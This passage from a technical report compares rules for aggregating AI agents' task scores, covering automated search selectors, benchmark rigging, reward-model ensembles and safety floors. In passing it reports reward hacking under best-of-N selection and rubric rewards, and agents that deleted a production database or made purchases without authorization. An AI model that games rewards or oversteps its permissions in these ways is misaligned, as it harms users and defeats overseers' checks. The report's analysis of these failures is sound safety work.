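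If the company is sure only that a permissions point is worth at least as much as any other, it can reject C but cannot choose between A and B. If it is sure the point is worth at least twice as much, it should keep A, even if its managers disagree about whether the ratio is 2 or 200.

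## Selecting parents during an automated search

A company choosing an agent to deploy must pick one, but an automated search for better agents can keep several. In each round, the search only needs to choose parents, the agents it will modify next. An agent that is poor on average can be a useful parent if it is the only one that solves some task, because a better agent descended from it may keep that solution. A search that always modified the agent with the highest mean in the company's table would choose B every time and never build on A, the best of the three at keeping to permissions.

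### Lexicase selection

Lexicase selection chooses a parent by looking at one task at a time:

1. Put the tasks in random order.
2. Keep only the agents with the best score on the first task.
3. Of those, keep only the best on the next task, and continue until one agent is left.
4. If the tasks run out first, pick one of the remaining agents at random.

The search reshuffles the tasks each time it selects a parent. In the company's table, no two agents tie for best on any task, so the search always selects the agent that scores best on the first task. That agent is B for code repair and test writing, C for web research and data entry, and A for permissions. The search therefore selects A with probability 1/5, and B and C with probability 2/5 each. In each draw, the first task is a dictator in Arrow's sense, but the dictator may be a different task in the next draw.

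The later tasks matter when agents tie, as they often do on pass-or-fail cases. Suppose agent X passes cases 1, 2 and 3, while agent Y passes cases 3 and 4. X wins if case 1 or 2 comes first, and Y wins if case 4 does. If case 3 comes first, both remain and the next case decides between them. Overall, X wins two times in three. A third agent that passed only case 3 could never win, because any other case would eliminate it.

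Lee Spector introduced lexicase selection in 2012 for genetic programming, which evolves a population of small programs by modifying the more promising ones. A 2014 paper by Thomas Helmuth, Spector and James Matheson applied it to "uncompromising" problems, where a solution must do as well as possible on every test case. The usual alternative was tournament selection, which draws a few programs at random and keeps the one with the best total score. *DALex* (Ni, Ding and Spector, 2024) explains that lexicase selection preserves specialists, programs with a high total error but very low errors on some cases. *A Performance Analysis of Lexicase-Based and Traditional Selection Methods in GP* (Geiger, Sobania and Rothlauf, 2024) reviews a decade of such work and reports that lexicase selection solved problems better than tournament selection and kept populations more diverse.

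Their own experiments, which compared selection methods on 26 problems of finding a formula that fits a set of data, gave more mixed results. With a fixed number of evaluations, a version of lexicase selection did best when each generation used only a tenth of the cases, which allowed a longer search. With a fixed 24 hours of computing, tournament selection with a carefully chosen tenth of the cases was one of the two best methods. All of this evidence comes from small programs and formulas, which, unlike language-model agents, give the same output every time.

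The version that did well, ε-lexicase, is meant for scores that rarely tie. It keeps every agent within a margin of the best score, based on the typical distance of the remaining agents' scores from their median. In web research the margin is two points, so A (66) and C (68) both stay in, and the choice between them depends on the next task. The selection probabilities become 30% for A, 40% for B and 30% for C, because A is now eliminated less often when C leads it narrowly.

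Ni and colleagues' own method, DALex, draws random task weights for each parent and picks the agent with the best weighted average. If the weights are spread over many orders of magnitude, the choice depends almost entirely on the task with the largest weight, as in lexicase selection. If all the weights are equal, DALex picks the agent with the highest mean.

### GEPA's selector

GEPA, one of the four search methods in the sixteen-agent comparison above, began as a way to improve prompts. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which a language model reads records of a parent's attempts at a few examples and rewrites one of the parent's prompts. If the new version beats its parent on those examples, the search scores it on a separate validation set and adds it to the pool of candidates.

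To choose the next parent, GEPA uses the scores on each validation item:

1. For every item, list the candidates that reached the highest score.
2. Drop any candidate that another one dominates, meaning that the other is at least as good on every item and better on at least one.
3. Pick a parent at random, with probability proportional to the number of items on which it is still listed.

This is called Pareto selection because the candidates that no other candidate dominates form a Pareto frontier. In the company's table, no candidate is dominated. A leads one task and B and C lead two each, so the probabilities are again 1/5, 2/5 and 2/5. The two methods differ when there are ties. In the example above, X is listed on three cases and Y on two, so GEPA would pick X with probability 3/5 rather than 2/3.

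Without ties, an agent's chance of selection under either method is the share of tasks on which it ranks first. Both methods then work like plurality voting, except that the votes set each agent's odds in a random draw. Like other rank-based rules, they ignore the size of a lead. That matters less here than in a final choice, because a poor parent uses up only a few evaluations and does not have to be deployed.

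Agrawal and colleagues compared their selector with two others, using the model Qwen3 8B and leaving the rest of the search unchanged. One always modified the candidate with the highest average, and the other, called beam search, kept the four highest. They ran the comparison separately on four benchmarks:

| Parent selection | HotpotQA (questions needing several documents) | IFBench (following instructions) | HoVer (checking claims) | PUPA (protecting private details) | Average |
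|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No search | 42.3 | 36.9 | 35.3 | 80.8 | 48.8 |
| Highest average | 58.3 | 30.4 | 45.3 | 85.5 | 54.9 |
| Four highest averages | 57.3 | 36.4 | 41.0 | 81.1 | 54.0 |
| GEPA | 62.3 | 38.6 | 52.3 | 91.9 | 61.3 |

GEPA's selector gained 12.4 points over the starting prompts, about twice the 6.1 points gained by always selecting the candidate with the best average score. On IFBench, the best-average rule left the system worse than no search. Searches using this rule improved quickly and then stalled, spending the rest of their budget on one candidate they could not improve. Beam search did no better than this rule on average, which suggests that keeping more candidates helps little if they are all good at the same things.

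*Harness-S* (November 2026) accounts for this overlap by choosing the group of parents that together solve the most validation tasks. Suppose one harness solves tasks 1 to 10, another solves 1 to 9, and a third solves only 11 and 12. The first two have the best averages but together solve only ten tasks, while the first and third solve twelve.

Other studies have found little benefit from changing how a search picks parents. *VideoHarness-SRSI* (2026) compared several rules, including picking the best candidate and picking one at random, over 18 searches for agents that answer questions about videos. The searches produced 1,556 candidates, and no rule had a consistent advantage on new questions. The language model that wrote the changes sometimes did not use its assigned parent, in up to about a quarter of cases under some rules, which would have made any difference between the rules harder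 to detect. Wang and colleagues also got mixed results when they tested how well such rules find the parent with the most room for improvement. GEPA's advantage on four benchmarks may therefore not carry over to other kinds of agent.

### What the search returns

A specialist helps only if the search can pass its strengths on to later candidates. GEPA has an optional step that tries to do this by combining prompts from two lines of descent. This step raised the average gain over six benchmarks from 12.2 to 13.3 points with GPT-4.1 Mini, but lowered it from 9.6 to 7.2 with Qwen3 8B, where the IFBench score fell to 28.2, below the starting prompt's 36.9.

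When its budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average on the validation set. In the company's example, the search would keep A, B and C as possible parents but return B. Although the search preserves specialists, this final step again lets high scores on some tasks fully offset low scores on others.

GEPA's 2026 successors mostly kept this arrangement. In *AdaGEPA*, Chen, Wang and Chen (2026) changed which examples the language model reads before it rewrites a prompt. Their search can still use a parent that is best on only a few items, but it measures progress and picks the winner by mean validation score. In *optimize_anything*, Agrawal, Lee and colleagues (2026) extended the method from prompts to any text, including code and whole agents. They warn that averaging during a search "hides which aspects are strong and which are weak", but their stated objective is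 still the highest average when the user wants one agent for unseen work.

The pool already contains every candidate's score on every item, so a developer could use any rule in this report to choose the final agent without running more evaluations. Maximin, for example, would select A.

A search can also limit compensation earlier, when it decides whether to admit a new version. *DarwinX* (2026) uses a rule similar to the stricter one that Wang and colleagues replayed. A child must have a net gain over its parent, and the sum of its losses must stay within a small tolerance. It must then pass a second, more thorough test before it can influence later rounds. If A were the parent and B the child, the net gain would be 20 points and the losses would total 44, so B would fail under any tolerance below 44. Rejecting B protects later generations from its collapse on permissions, but it also discards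 the pool's best agent at programming. To keep B's programming ability available while still guarding against that collapse in the final agent, a search could keep B as a parent and apply the limit on losses only to the agent it returns.

### Sending each job to a specialist

The search can return the best candidate in the shared pool for each task instead of a single agent, as one mode of *optimize_anything* does. The company would then get B for programming, C for research and data entry, and A for permissions. Those scores average 79.6, almost ten points above B's average.

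This requires knowing which task a job belongs to. *Adaptive-GEPA* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets the search learn this too. Its system contains a router and up to five specialist programs, each with a short description. The router is a language model that reads the request and the descriptions, then picks a program. The search can rewrite the router's instructions, a description or a program, and can add or remove specialists. The search chooses parents by GEPA's method and returns the system with the highest mean validation score.

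The team tested it on a mix of four kinds of request, again with Qwen3 8B. They gave the same nominal budget of 18,000 scored runs to a single evolving program, and also to four programs evolved separately and matched to requests by their true labels:

| System | HotpotQA | AIME (competition mathematics) | PUPA | LiveBench (writing to instructions) | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting program | 26.0 | 32.0 | 76.7 | 75.8 | 52.6 |
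| One evolved program | 54.1 | 36.7 | 67.8 | 91.4 | 62.5 |
| Router and specialists | 58.2 | 47.3 | 91.8 | 85.0 | 70.6 |
| Separate programs, true labels | 63.5 | 42.0 | 92.4 | 94.2 | 73.0 |

Choosing by the mean allowed the single program's score on PUPA, the privacy benchmark, to fall by nine points while its average rose by about ten, because a 28-point gain on HotpotQA more than offset the loss. The routed system improved on all four kinds of request. It ended with four specialists, and the router's choice of specialist matched the kind of request in all 651 tests.

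With the stronger model GPT-4.1, the lead over a single program shrank to 1.7 points (71.5 against 69.8), and the single program did slightly better on PUPA. Each result comes from one search, and the researchers saw some test scores during development. They also warn that PUPA can reward a program for sending an empty request, which reveals nothing private but is useless. The four kinds of request are easy to tell apart, so the experiment doesn't show how a router would handle overlapping ones.

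Overlap is a serious problem for the company because every job requires the agent to keep to its permissions. A request to repair code would go to B, which scores 98 on code repair but only 26 on permissions. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database was also a coding agent. The company would therefore have to route jobs partly by what they let the agent access. It could send any job with access to customer data to A and give B only the repairs where it can't do lasting damage.

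### When scores are too noisy to choose by

All of these methods assume that a higher score usually means a better candidate. In *The Resolution Hypothesis* (November 2026), Zeng, Lan and colleagues tested this assumption with 100 skills, which are written instructions that an agent reads before it starts work. They ran an agent with each skill 8 to 15 times on 11 command-line tasks. A selection rule could use only the result of the first attempt with each skill on a task. The researchers used the remaining attempts to estimate which skills were really better.

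Choosing between two skills by that one result picked the better one 49.7% of the time, no better than chance. GEPA's selection rule, which used two attempts, was right 48.6% of the time. Language models that read the full record of an attempt were right between 45% and 49% of the time.

Some skills were better than others. In a separate pool of 100 skills and ten tasks, the researchers estimated that the agent would succeed 61.8% of the time with the best skill for each task. The same calculation on simulated skills of equal quality gave 58.4%, so real differences between skills added only about three points beyond luck.

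Differences that small are very hard to see. If one skill succeeds with probability *p* and a worse one with probability *q*, and a coin toss settles ties, then one attempt with each identifies the better skill with probability

1/2 + (*p* − *q*)/2.

For success rates of 55% and 50%, that is 52.5%. With 16 attempts each it is about 61%, and with 100 attempts about 76%.

Noise can also make an agent look like a specialist when it isn't. Suppose ten identical agents each have a 10% chance of solving a hard case. If each tries it once, there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. Lexicase selection and GEPA would both treat a success as a rare skill worth preserving.

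The same problem affected whole searches. Zeng and colleagues retested every version from repeated runs of GEPA and SkillOpt-Lite on 18 validation tasks. Scores had risen by 7 to 9 points during the searches, but on retesting the change ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2. A version with one lucky score becomes the one that later versions are compared with, and versions that are actually better can't match its score.

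In SkillOpt-Lite, averaging 16 attempts per validation task raised the mean final score from 61.4% to 64.4% and the best agent's score from 64.8% to 72.7%, but it takes 16 times as many validation attempts. The robot-control experiments in *Scale and Selection* also show that selection can work with enough evidence. The run with five training cases failed, but with more cases the search raised success on new cases from 51% to 67%.

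Selection looks more effective on a benchmark of engineering work. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) had 14 models attempt long projects, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database, eight times each. It scored the finished work on cases the agent could use during development and on hidden cases. On 21 projects, picking the attempt with the best development score raised the hidden score by 6.4 points over a random attempt, which is 52% of the gain from picking the attempt with the best hidden score. The hidden score improved on 20 of the 21 projects.

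Zeng and colleagues chose instructions for an agent that behaves differently on every attempt, so a single pass or fail is weak evidence of how useful the instructions are. Cole and colleagues chose among finished programs and designs, which don't change, so testing one again should give much the same score. Their scores also measured how good the work was, not just whether it passed. The attempts they chose among differed more in quality too, since a perfect choice would have gained about 12 points.

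Selection in *OWE-Bench* worked less well where the visible cases were a poor guide to the hidden ones. In software projects it recovered only 34% of the possible gain, and one attempt in seven passed every visible check but scored zero on the hidden work. On a project to detect faults in machine bearings, every attempt had a perfect development score, so the score could not rank them. Running more attempts also leaves less time for each. In a test on five projects, one full-length run beat whichever of two half-length runs had the higher development score by 5.7 points.

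An evolving harness is closer to the skills than to the finished designs, because the search selects an agent whose next attempt may go differently. A search with one attempt per case will therefore have difficulty detecting an improvement of a few points, but a collapse is much easier to detect. With 20 permissions cases and one attempt at each, A would outscore B more than 99% of the time, so the search can still avoid returning an agent like B.

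## What happens when the combined score becomes the target

A developer who knows how a customer or a leaderboard combines scores can work on whatever raises the combined score with the least effort. An automated search does the same without anyone intending it. The aggregation rule therefore affects which agents get built as well as which one wins.

### Where each rule directs effort

Suppose B's developer wants the company to choose B and can add points on any task. Under the equal-weight mean, an extra point on any task adds 0.2 to B's result, so the developer will work on whichever task is easiest to improve. Under the minimum, only the permissions score matters at first. Raising it from 26 to 64 raises B's result by the same 38 points, while extra points on other tasks add nothing. At 64, permissions is tied with web research and data entry as B's lowest score, and the developer has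 to improve all three to raise the result further.

Under the Borda count, a higher score on a task helps B only if it moves B past a rival. Raising web research from 64 to 69 moves B past both A and C, which makes the totals seven for B, five for C and three for A. Raising permissions by 39 points, from 26 to 65, adds nothing to B's total because A has 66. Even a perfect permissions score would only tie B with C at six. The developer therefore gains more from narrowly overtaking rivals at web research than from fixing B's low permissions score.

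The rules differ in how many tasks B needs a perfect score on to come first. It needs none under the mean, because it already leads, one under the Borda count (either web research or data entry), and three under the minimum. C needs a perfect score on only one task to come first under the minimum, but that task has to be permissions.

The same incentives arise in training, where many programs grade a model's answers against a rubric, a checklist of weighted criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) explains that under the usual weighted sum, an answer that misses a critical criterion can make up the lost reward by meeting easier ones, and that training pushes a model towards doing this. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) adds that a sum rewards improving an already satisfactory score as much as improving an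 unacceptably low one.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them, so meeting additional criteria can no longer make up for such failures. However, more hard prompts may become useless for GRPO, because all of a model's answers to them get zero.

### Training on the test

A more direct way to raise a benchmark score is to train a model on the benchmark's own data. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko and colleagues ask how many tasks a developer would have to train on to put a given model first. They treat this as bribery in an election, with tasks as voters and models as candidates. In shift bribery, someone pays voters to move one candidate up their ballots without reordering the others. Training on a task likewise moves one model up that task's ranking.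 The price for each task is the same however far the model moves, so a developer who trains on a task may as well push the model to the top.

Finding the cheapest set of tasks is NP-hard under the Borda count and the mean win rate. No known algorithm solves every such problem quickly as the tables grow, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

This result does little to protect a particular leaderboard, because it concerns the worst possible tables and a developer faces only one. BIG-Bench Hard, a suite of reasoning tests, has 24 tasks, which allow about 16.8 million sets, few enough for a computer to check them all. MMLU's 57 subjects allow far too many sets for that, but Gordienko and colleagues still found exact answers with integer-programming software. A developer also doesn't need the set that takes the least effort, and fast approximate methods can find one that takes reasonably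 little.

When the combined score is the mean, the problem is easy for a table of any size. The developer sorts the tasks by how many points the model could gain on each, then picks from the largest gain down until the total covers the gap to the leader.

The researchers calculated the smallest number of tasks for every model in the two suites, assuming that training on a task brings a perfect score. The medians across models were:

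| Rule | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mean | 13 (54%) | 16 (28%) |
| Median | 12 (50%) | 23 (40%) |
| Pairwise majority | 12 (50%) | 29 (51%) |
| Mean win rate | 22 (92%) | 44.5 (78%) |

The win rate is much harder to rig than the mean because once a model has beaten every rival on a task, a larger lead there adds nothing. Suppose a middling model scores 40 on every task and beats half its rivals on each, while the leader averages 70 and beats 95% of its rivals. The middling model can match the leader's mean by scoring 100 on half the tasks, but to match the leader's win rate it has to come first on 90% of them.

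The medians describe a typical model, but the models most likely to take first place are already near the top. On BIG-Bench Hard, about 44 models could come first under the mean by training on five tasks or fewer, compared with about 22 under the mean win rate and 15 under pairwise majority. For these strong models, pairwise majority was the hardest rule to rig. On MMLU, three of the 22 models could do this under the mean, but only the model already in first place could under the mean win rate or pairwise majority.

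The study counts tasks rather than points, which suits a developer with a complete answer key. But Gordienko and colleagues note that real leaks may raise scores only partly and can lower the model's scores on other tasks. Rank-based rules could be much easier to exploit with small gains on many tasks. On a leaderboard with thousands of models, one extra point might move a model past hundreds of rivals, just as five points in web research were enough for B.

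The researchers did not test ranking agents by their minimum score. To win under that rule, a developer has to raise every score below the highest minimum among its rivals. B would have to improve on three tasks to beat A, but only because A has no weak task. If the company retired A, C could beat B with a still very poor permissions score, by raising it from 10 to 27.

### Weights that anticipate the response

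A benchmark designer who expects developers to pursue the score can choose the weights with that in mind. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a principal–agent problem, in which one party sets a reward and another decides how to work for it. The designer publishes a weight for each test item, and a lab then chooses how much to spend on each kind of improvement. Because the lab dislikes risk, it finds items with unpredictable scores less attractive. The designer wants to maximize the value to society minus the lab's costs, including the cost of bearing that risk.

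If work on one item does not affect the others and their random errors are independent, the best weight for an item is

*v* = *w* · *x* / (*x* + *r*·*s*).

Here *w* is the value to society of a point on the item, *x* is how easily the item improves, *s* is the variance of its score, and *r* is the lab's aversion to risk. Without noise, the best weight is *w*, however hard the item is to improve, because the lab already takes its own costs into account. Noise reduces the weight, especially for items that are hard to improve.

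Suppose a point on permissions is worth ten times as much as a point on code repair (*w* = 10 against 1), but permissions is harder to improve (*x* = 1 against 4) and noisier (*s* = 3 against 1). With *r* = 1, the best weights are 2.5 for permissions and 0.8 for code repair, a ratio of about three to one instead of ten to one. If more test cases cut the variance on permissions from 3 to 0.5, the best weight for permissions would rise to 6.7. A designer who wants labs to work on permissions should therefore measure it well before giving it a large weight.

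The discount is only meant for setting incentives. A company choosing between finished agents, whose developers will never see how it weights the tasks, has no reason to give a task less weight because scores on it are hard to improve.

Haupt and colleagues used a family of four-billion-parameter models to estimate the cost of improving performance on items in OLMES, a collection of multiple-choice tests. A 10% improvement cost $385 for an item at the 10th percentile of cost and about $36,000 for one at the 90th. Fine-tuning on example answers was the cheapest method for half of the items. Where more pretraining was the cheapest method, items cost a median of 29 times as much to improve as the fine-tuning items. The researchers conclude that weighting all items equally would steer labs towards those that fine-tuning can improve.

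This prediction comes from the model and from small models' costs, not from observing what labs do. The study also measures value by what workers want AI to do, which leaves out harm to everyone else, and it does not calculate a final set of weights. The model covers only weighted sums, so it does not compare different rules for combining scores.

### Publishing only the good scores

Developers can also raise a score without improving anything by choosing which results to publish. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which users choose between answers from two anonymous models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to Llama 4's release.

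Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they tried the practice themselves. They entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The researchers also simulated the effect of testing more versions, but the paper's figures conflict. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, and another about 50 points from 20.

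Picking the best of several results inflates any combined score, and it inflates noisy ones more. Suppose A's developer tests ten identical copies of A on the company's suite, with 50 cases per task, and reports the best result. A's true score is 66 on every task, but the highest of the ten means will average about 70.6, a gain of 4.6 points and enough to pass B's 70. A single copy's minimum would average 58, but the highest of the ten minimums will average nearly 65, a gain of about 6.5 points.

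Leaving out a task can mislead a buyer even more. If C's developer does not report the permissions score and the company ignores the gap, C's minimum rises from 10 to 68, which beats A's 66. Choosing by minimum score had given the company the most protection, but it now selects C, the agent with the lowest score on any task. C's mean rises from 56.4 to 68, and its win rate from 60% to 75%. B's mean would rise from 70 to 81 if its developer did the same.

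The company can remove this incentive by counting every missing score as zero. That is harsh on a developer who could not afford the test, so the company should run the test itself for a task as important as permissions. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena permanently publish every result, including those for private versions, and set a public limit on private testing, such as three versions at a time.

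They also tested the effect of training on the leaderboard's data by fine-tuning a model on several mixes of examples, keeping the training budget the same. Increasing the share of Arena data from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Other tasks showed little benefit.

### Mean and minimum under heavy selection

Experiments with reward models compare the mean and the minimum more directly. A reward model learns from human preferences to score a language model's answers. Selecting the highest-scoring of many answers tends to pick answers that the reward model overrates, so researchers combine several reward models in an ensemble. Suppose five reward models each score a good answer 0.6. Four of them score a bad answer 0.1, and the fifth mistakenly scores it 3.0. The bad answer then has a higher mean than the good one,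 0.68, but a lower minimum, 0.1.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, ran the first study of this kind for language models. They trained five small reward models on preference labels, a quarter of which they had deliberately made wrong. For each prompt, they generated up to 12,500 answers, chose the one with the highest combined score, and measured its quality with a much larger reward model. When the combined score was the mean of the five models' scores, quality rose at first and then fell as the number of answers grew. Quality did not fall when they used the minimum instead, and when all the labels were correct, it did not fall under either rule.

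Later in 2023, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*. They used human preference data and picked the best of 64 summaries or 32 dialogue responses. The table shows how often a larger reward model rated the chosen output above an unselected one from the same language model. Each ensemble had five separately pretrained members.

| Task and size of reward models | Single model | Mean of five | Minimum of five |
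|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Summaries, 220 million parameters | 68.5% | 72.1% | 72.7% |
| Summaries, 3 billion parameters | 85.3% | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Dialogue, 220 million parameters | 72.7% | 75.2% | 74.1% |
| Dialogue, 3 billion parameters | 77.9% | 81.6% | 79.2% |

The mean and the minimum both beat a single reward model, but the minimum beat the mean only for summaries with the smallest reward models, and only slightly.

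Later work has not shown a clear advantage for the minimum either. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) retrained the reward models over several rounds. The mean gave no significant gain over the latest reward model alone, and both the mean and the minimum benefited most from larger reward models. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, used five judges to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The minimum picked a correct answer for 13 problems and the mean for 12, although 44 had at least one correct answer among the 32. The language model that wrote the answers was weak, so this test could not detect a small difference between the rules.

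Taking the minimum clearly won when there were thousands of answers per prompt and many labels were wrong. With 32 or 64 answers, the choice of rule mattered little. The studies differ in other ways too, but this pattern fits the idea that the minimum helps most when there are many candidates to choose from and individual scores are unreliable. An automated search that proposes five harnesses in each of ten rounds produces only 50 candidates, so it is closer to the smaller experiments.

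Neither rule helps when all the scores share an error. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, training against an ensemble led a model to write about half of its dialogue responses as lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Every member of the ensemble favoured lists, so even the minimum of their scores would have been high. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that training on the average of enough unbiased reward models approaches the best possible result, but that adding more models does not remove a bias they all share.

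Afrin and Shihab express the loss as an effective number of judges. If *J* judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, their mean is as accurate as that of

*J* / (1 + (*J* − 1)·*ρ*)

independent judges. Five judges with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7. In one of the study's tests, four real judges were worth about 1.5. The researchers also prove that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal a shared error, because an answer that fools all of them looks the same as a good one. Finding the error takes outside evidence, such as a program that checks the answer.

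These experiments apply only partly to choosing agents by their task scores. Five reward models are five attempts to measure the same quality, so if one disagrees sharply with the others, it is probably wrong. Agent B's scores of 98 on code repair and 26 on permissions measure different things, so both may be accurate despite the gap between them.

A robotics study comes closer to the company's problem because it combines two different goals. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a model proposed several movements for a robot arm. A simulator predicted the result of each movement, and the system chose the one with the highest sum of a safety score and a progress score, weighted equally. A movement predicted to break a safety rule can therefore still be chosen if it makes enough progress.

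Without selection, the robot completed 43.8% of its attempts safely and broke a safety rule in 10.3%. Choosing among 75 movements with an accurate simulator raised safe completions to 49.8% and cut violations to 4.5%. When the researchers added errors to the simulator, safe completions reached 47.0% and violations fell only to 9.1%.

The researchers also tried a rule that does not let progress offset a predicted violation. It discards every movement that the simulator predicts will be unsafe, then picks the remaining one with the most progress. With noise in the simulator's predictions, the rule chose an unsafe movement in 95 decisions when it had five candidates and in 161 when it had 75. A larger pool was more likely to contain a movement that made good progress and that the simulator wrongly rated as safe.

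## What each rule means for safety

The robot's filter rules out predicted violations completely, while an average, a minimum or a Borda count sets no such limit. Whether the company needs such a limit depends on what it could lose, who would bear the loss, and whether anyone is trying to cause it.

### Losses that gains should not offset

The permissions task fails two of the conditions for using a mean, because a loss there may be irreversible and may fall on customers who gain nothing. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that had seemed capable in internal tests but took unauthorized actions in real use. An assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, bought something without the user's confirmation.

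The weights in an average usually reflect how often each kind of job comes up in ordinary use, but an attacker chooses whichever job the agent handles worst. Worst-case rules assume an opponent who puts all the weight on an agent's weakest task, and an attacker can do exactly that. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, which try to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but an attacker who finds a trick that still works can use it repeatedly. OpenAI has further safeguards behind the refusals, so a successful trick need not lead to a successful attack.

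### What each rule does with such a loss

Under the mean, gains on some tasks can offset losses on others. Because scores stop at 100, the company could give permissions more than 46% of the weight, which would make B's 40-point loss on that task impossible to offset. But ten extra points on permissions would then make up for losing eight points on every other task, which the company may not want either.

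Under a rank-based rule, an agent that fails badly on the permissions task loses one vote out of five, however far its score drops. In a suite of fifty tasks, it would lose one vote out of fifty.

Maximin rejects B and C, but it would also reject much better agents. Suppose a fourth candidate, D, scores 95 on permissions, 90 on code repair, test writing and data entry, and 60 on web research. D oversteps its permissions in 5% of test cases, compared with 34% for A. Maximin still selects A, because D's lowest score, 60, is below A's lowest score, 66. The rule gives a low score on web research the same weight as an equally low score on permissions, even though a mediocre research summary may just waste an hour of someone's time.

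None of these rules uses any information about which task can cause serious harm. The company has to supply that information itself.

### A reliability score that leaves safety out

Rabanser and colleagues supply it by treating safety separately from everything else. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks: GAIA, which has 165 general-assistant cases, and 26 airline customer-service cases from τ-bench. Their overall reliability score is the equal-weight mean of three parts:

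- **Consistency:** whether repeated runs of the same case give similar results, take similar steps and use similar resources.
- **Predictability:** whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- **Robustness:** whether the agent still succeeds when tools fail, data formats change or the user words a request differently.

They leave safety out of the average because violations are rare, and averaging would hide the catastrophes of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. Instead, they treat any deterioration in safety as a breach of a hard constraint, which an agent must meet whatever its other scores are. They also suggest that an organisation set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial into production.

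Their safety score still contains an average. A language model reads the record of each attempt and looks for violations, such as an unauthorised change to a booking. Each attempt with a violation gets a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, according to its worst violation, and

safety = 1 − (share of attempts with a violation) × (mean severity of those attempts).

Two very different agents can get the same result:

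| | Attempts with a violation | Severity of each | Safety score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Agent with rare, grave violations** | 1% | 1 | 0.99 |
| **Agent with more frequent, minor ones** | 4% | 0.25 | 0.99 |

At these rates, one agent would commit ten grave violations over 1,000 jobs, and the other would commit 40 minor ones. In the formula, committing a quarter as many violations offsets each one being four times as severe. A company that required a safety score of at least 0.99 would therefore accept both agents, even though the first might delete ten databases.

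The researchers also report the share of attempts without a violation and a separate harm score, which is 1 minus the mean severity of violations. The harm score is 0 for the agent with grave violations and 0.75 for the other. But a company that sets a limit on this score alone could be misled. If the first agent also began committing minor violations in another 4% of attempts, its harm score would improve from 0 to 0.6 because the mean severity would fall, even though it committed just as many grave violations as before. A limit on the number of grave violations avoids this problem, and Rabanser and colleagues provide the figures needed to apply one on τ-bench, where they count violations at each level of severity.

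On τ-bench, the newest models had far fewer violations than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind, and grave violations were rare. Rare violations are hard to rule out through testing. An agent with a 1% chance of a grave violation on each attempt would have a 27% chance of completing 130 attempts (five runs of each of the 26 cases) without one. The company would need about 300 independent attempts without a violation to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and no feasible number of test runs could show that an agent met a standard that strict.

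### Floors followed by a mean

A floor is a minimum score that an agent must reach on a task whatever its other scores are. A company can combine floors with an average in this way:

1. Set a floor on each task where gains elsewhere should not offset a serious loss.
2. Discard every agent that falls below any of the floors.
3. Choose the remaining agent with the highest mean.

With a floor of 60 on permissions, B and C drop out and the company keeps A. If D is also available, it passes the floor and wins with a mean of 85. The floor therefore protects the company on permissions without forcing it to reject D for its web research score.

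Like the mean, this rule satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, because whether an agent passes depends only on its own scores. But the company needs to know what a given score on permissions means. A score of 60 means the agent may overstep in up to 40% of the test cases, which is a very weak standard for an agent with access to customers' data.

A floor of 95 would exclude A, B and C, leaving the company with no agent unless D were available. The other rules always produce a winner, even when every candidate is dangerous. With a floor, the company can reject every agent for the job and then give them safer work or keep a person in charge.

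Once an agent clears the floor, higher scores on other tasks can still make up for a lower score on permissions. An agent that scored 61 on permissions and 68 on everything else would replace A, because its mean of 66.6 is higher. If the company would regret losing those five points on permissions, it should raise the floor or give permissions more weight in the mean.

A company can also set a floor relative to the agent it already has, such as allowing a new version to score at most three points lower. If each version is compared with the one before it, ten replacements can lower the score by 30 points without breaking the rule. Comparing every version with the same original agent prevents this.

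### A floor in an automated search

*PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) builds such a floor into a search that teaches coding agents to write more secure programs. The agents needed this teaching because they did not reliably carry lessons from one session to the next. When shown a failing security test, they fixed the flaw 85.7% of the time, but in a new session they introduced the same kind of flaw in 26.7% of attempts, about as often as agents that had never seen the earlier failure.

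The search, also called PRECEPT, leaves the model unchanged and revises a library of security principles that the agent reads before it writes code. It looks for the library that produces the largest share of programs that are both working and secure, under one condition:

share of working programs with the library ≥ share without any library − 3 points.

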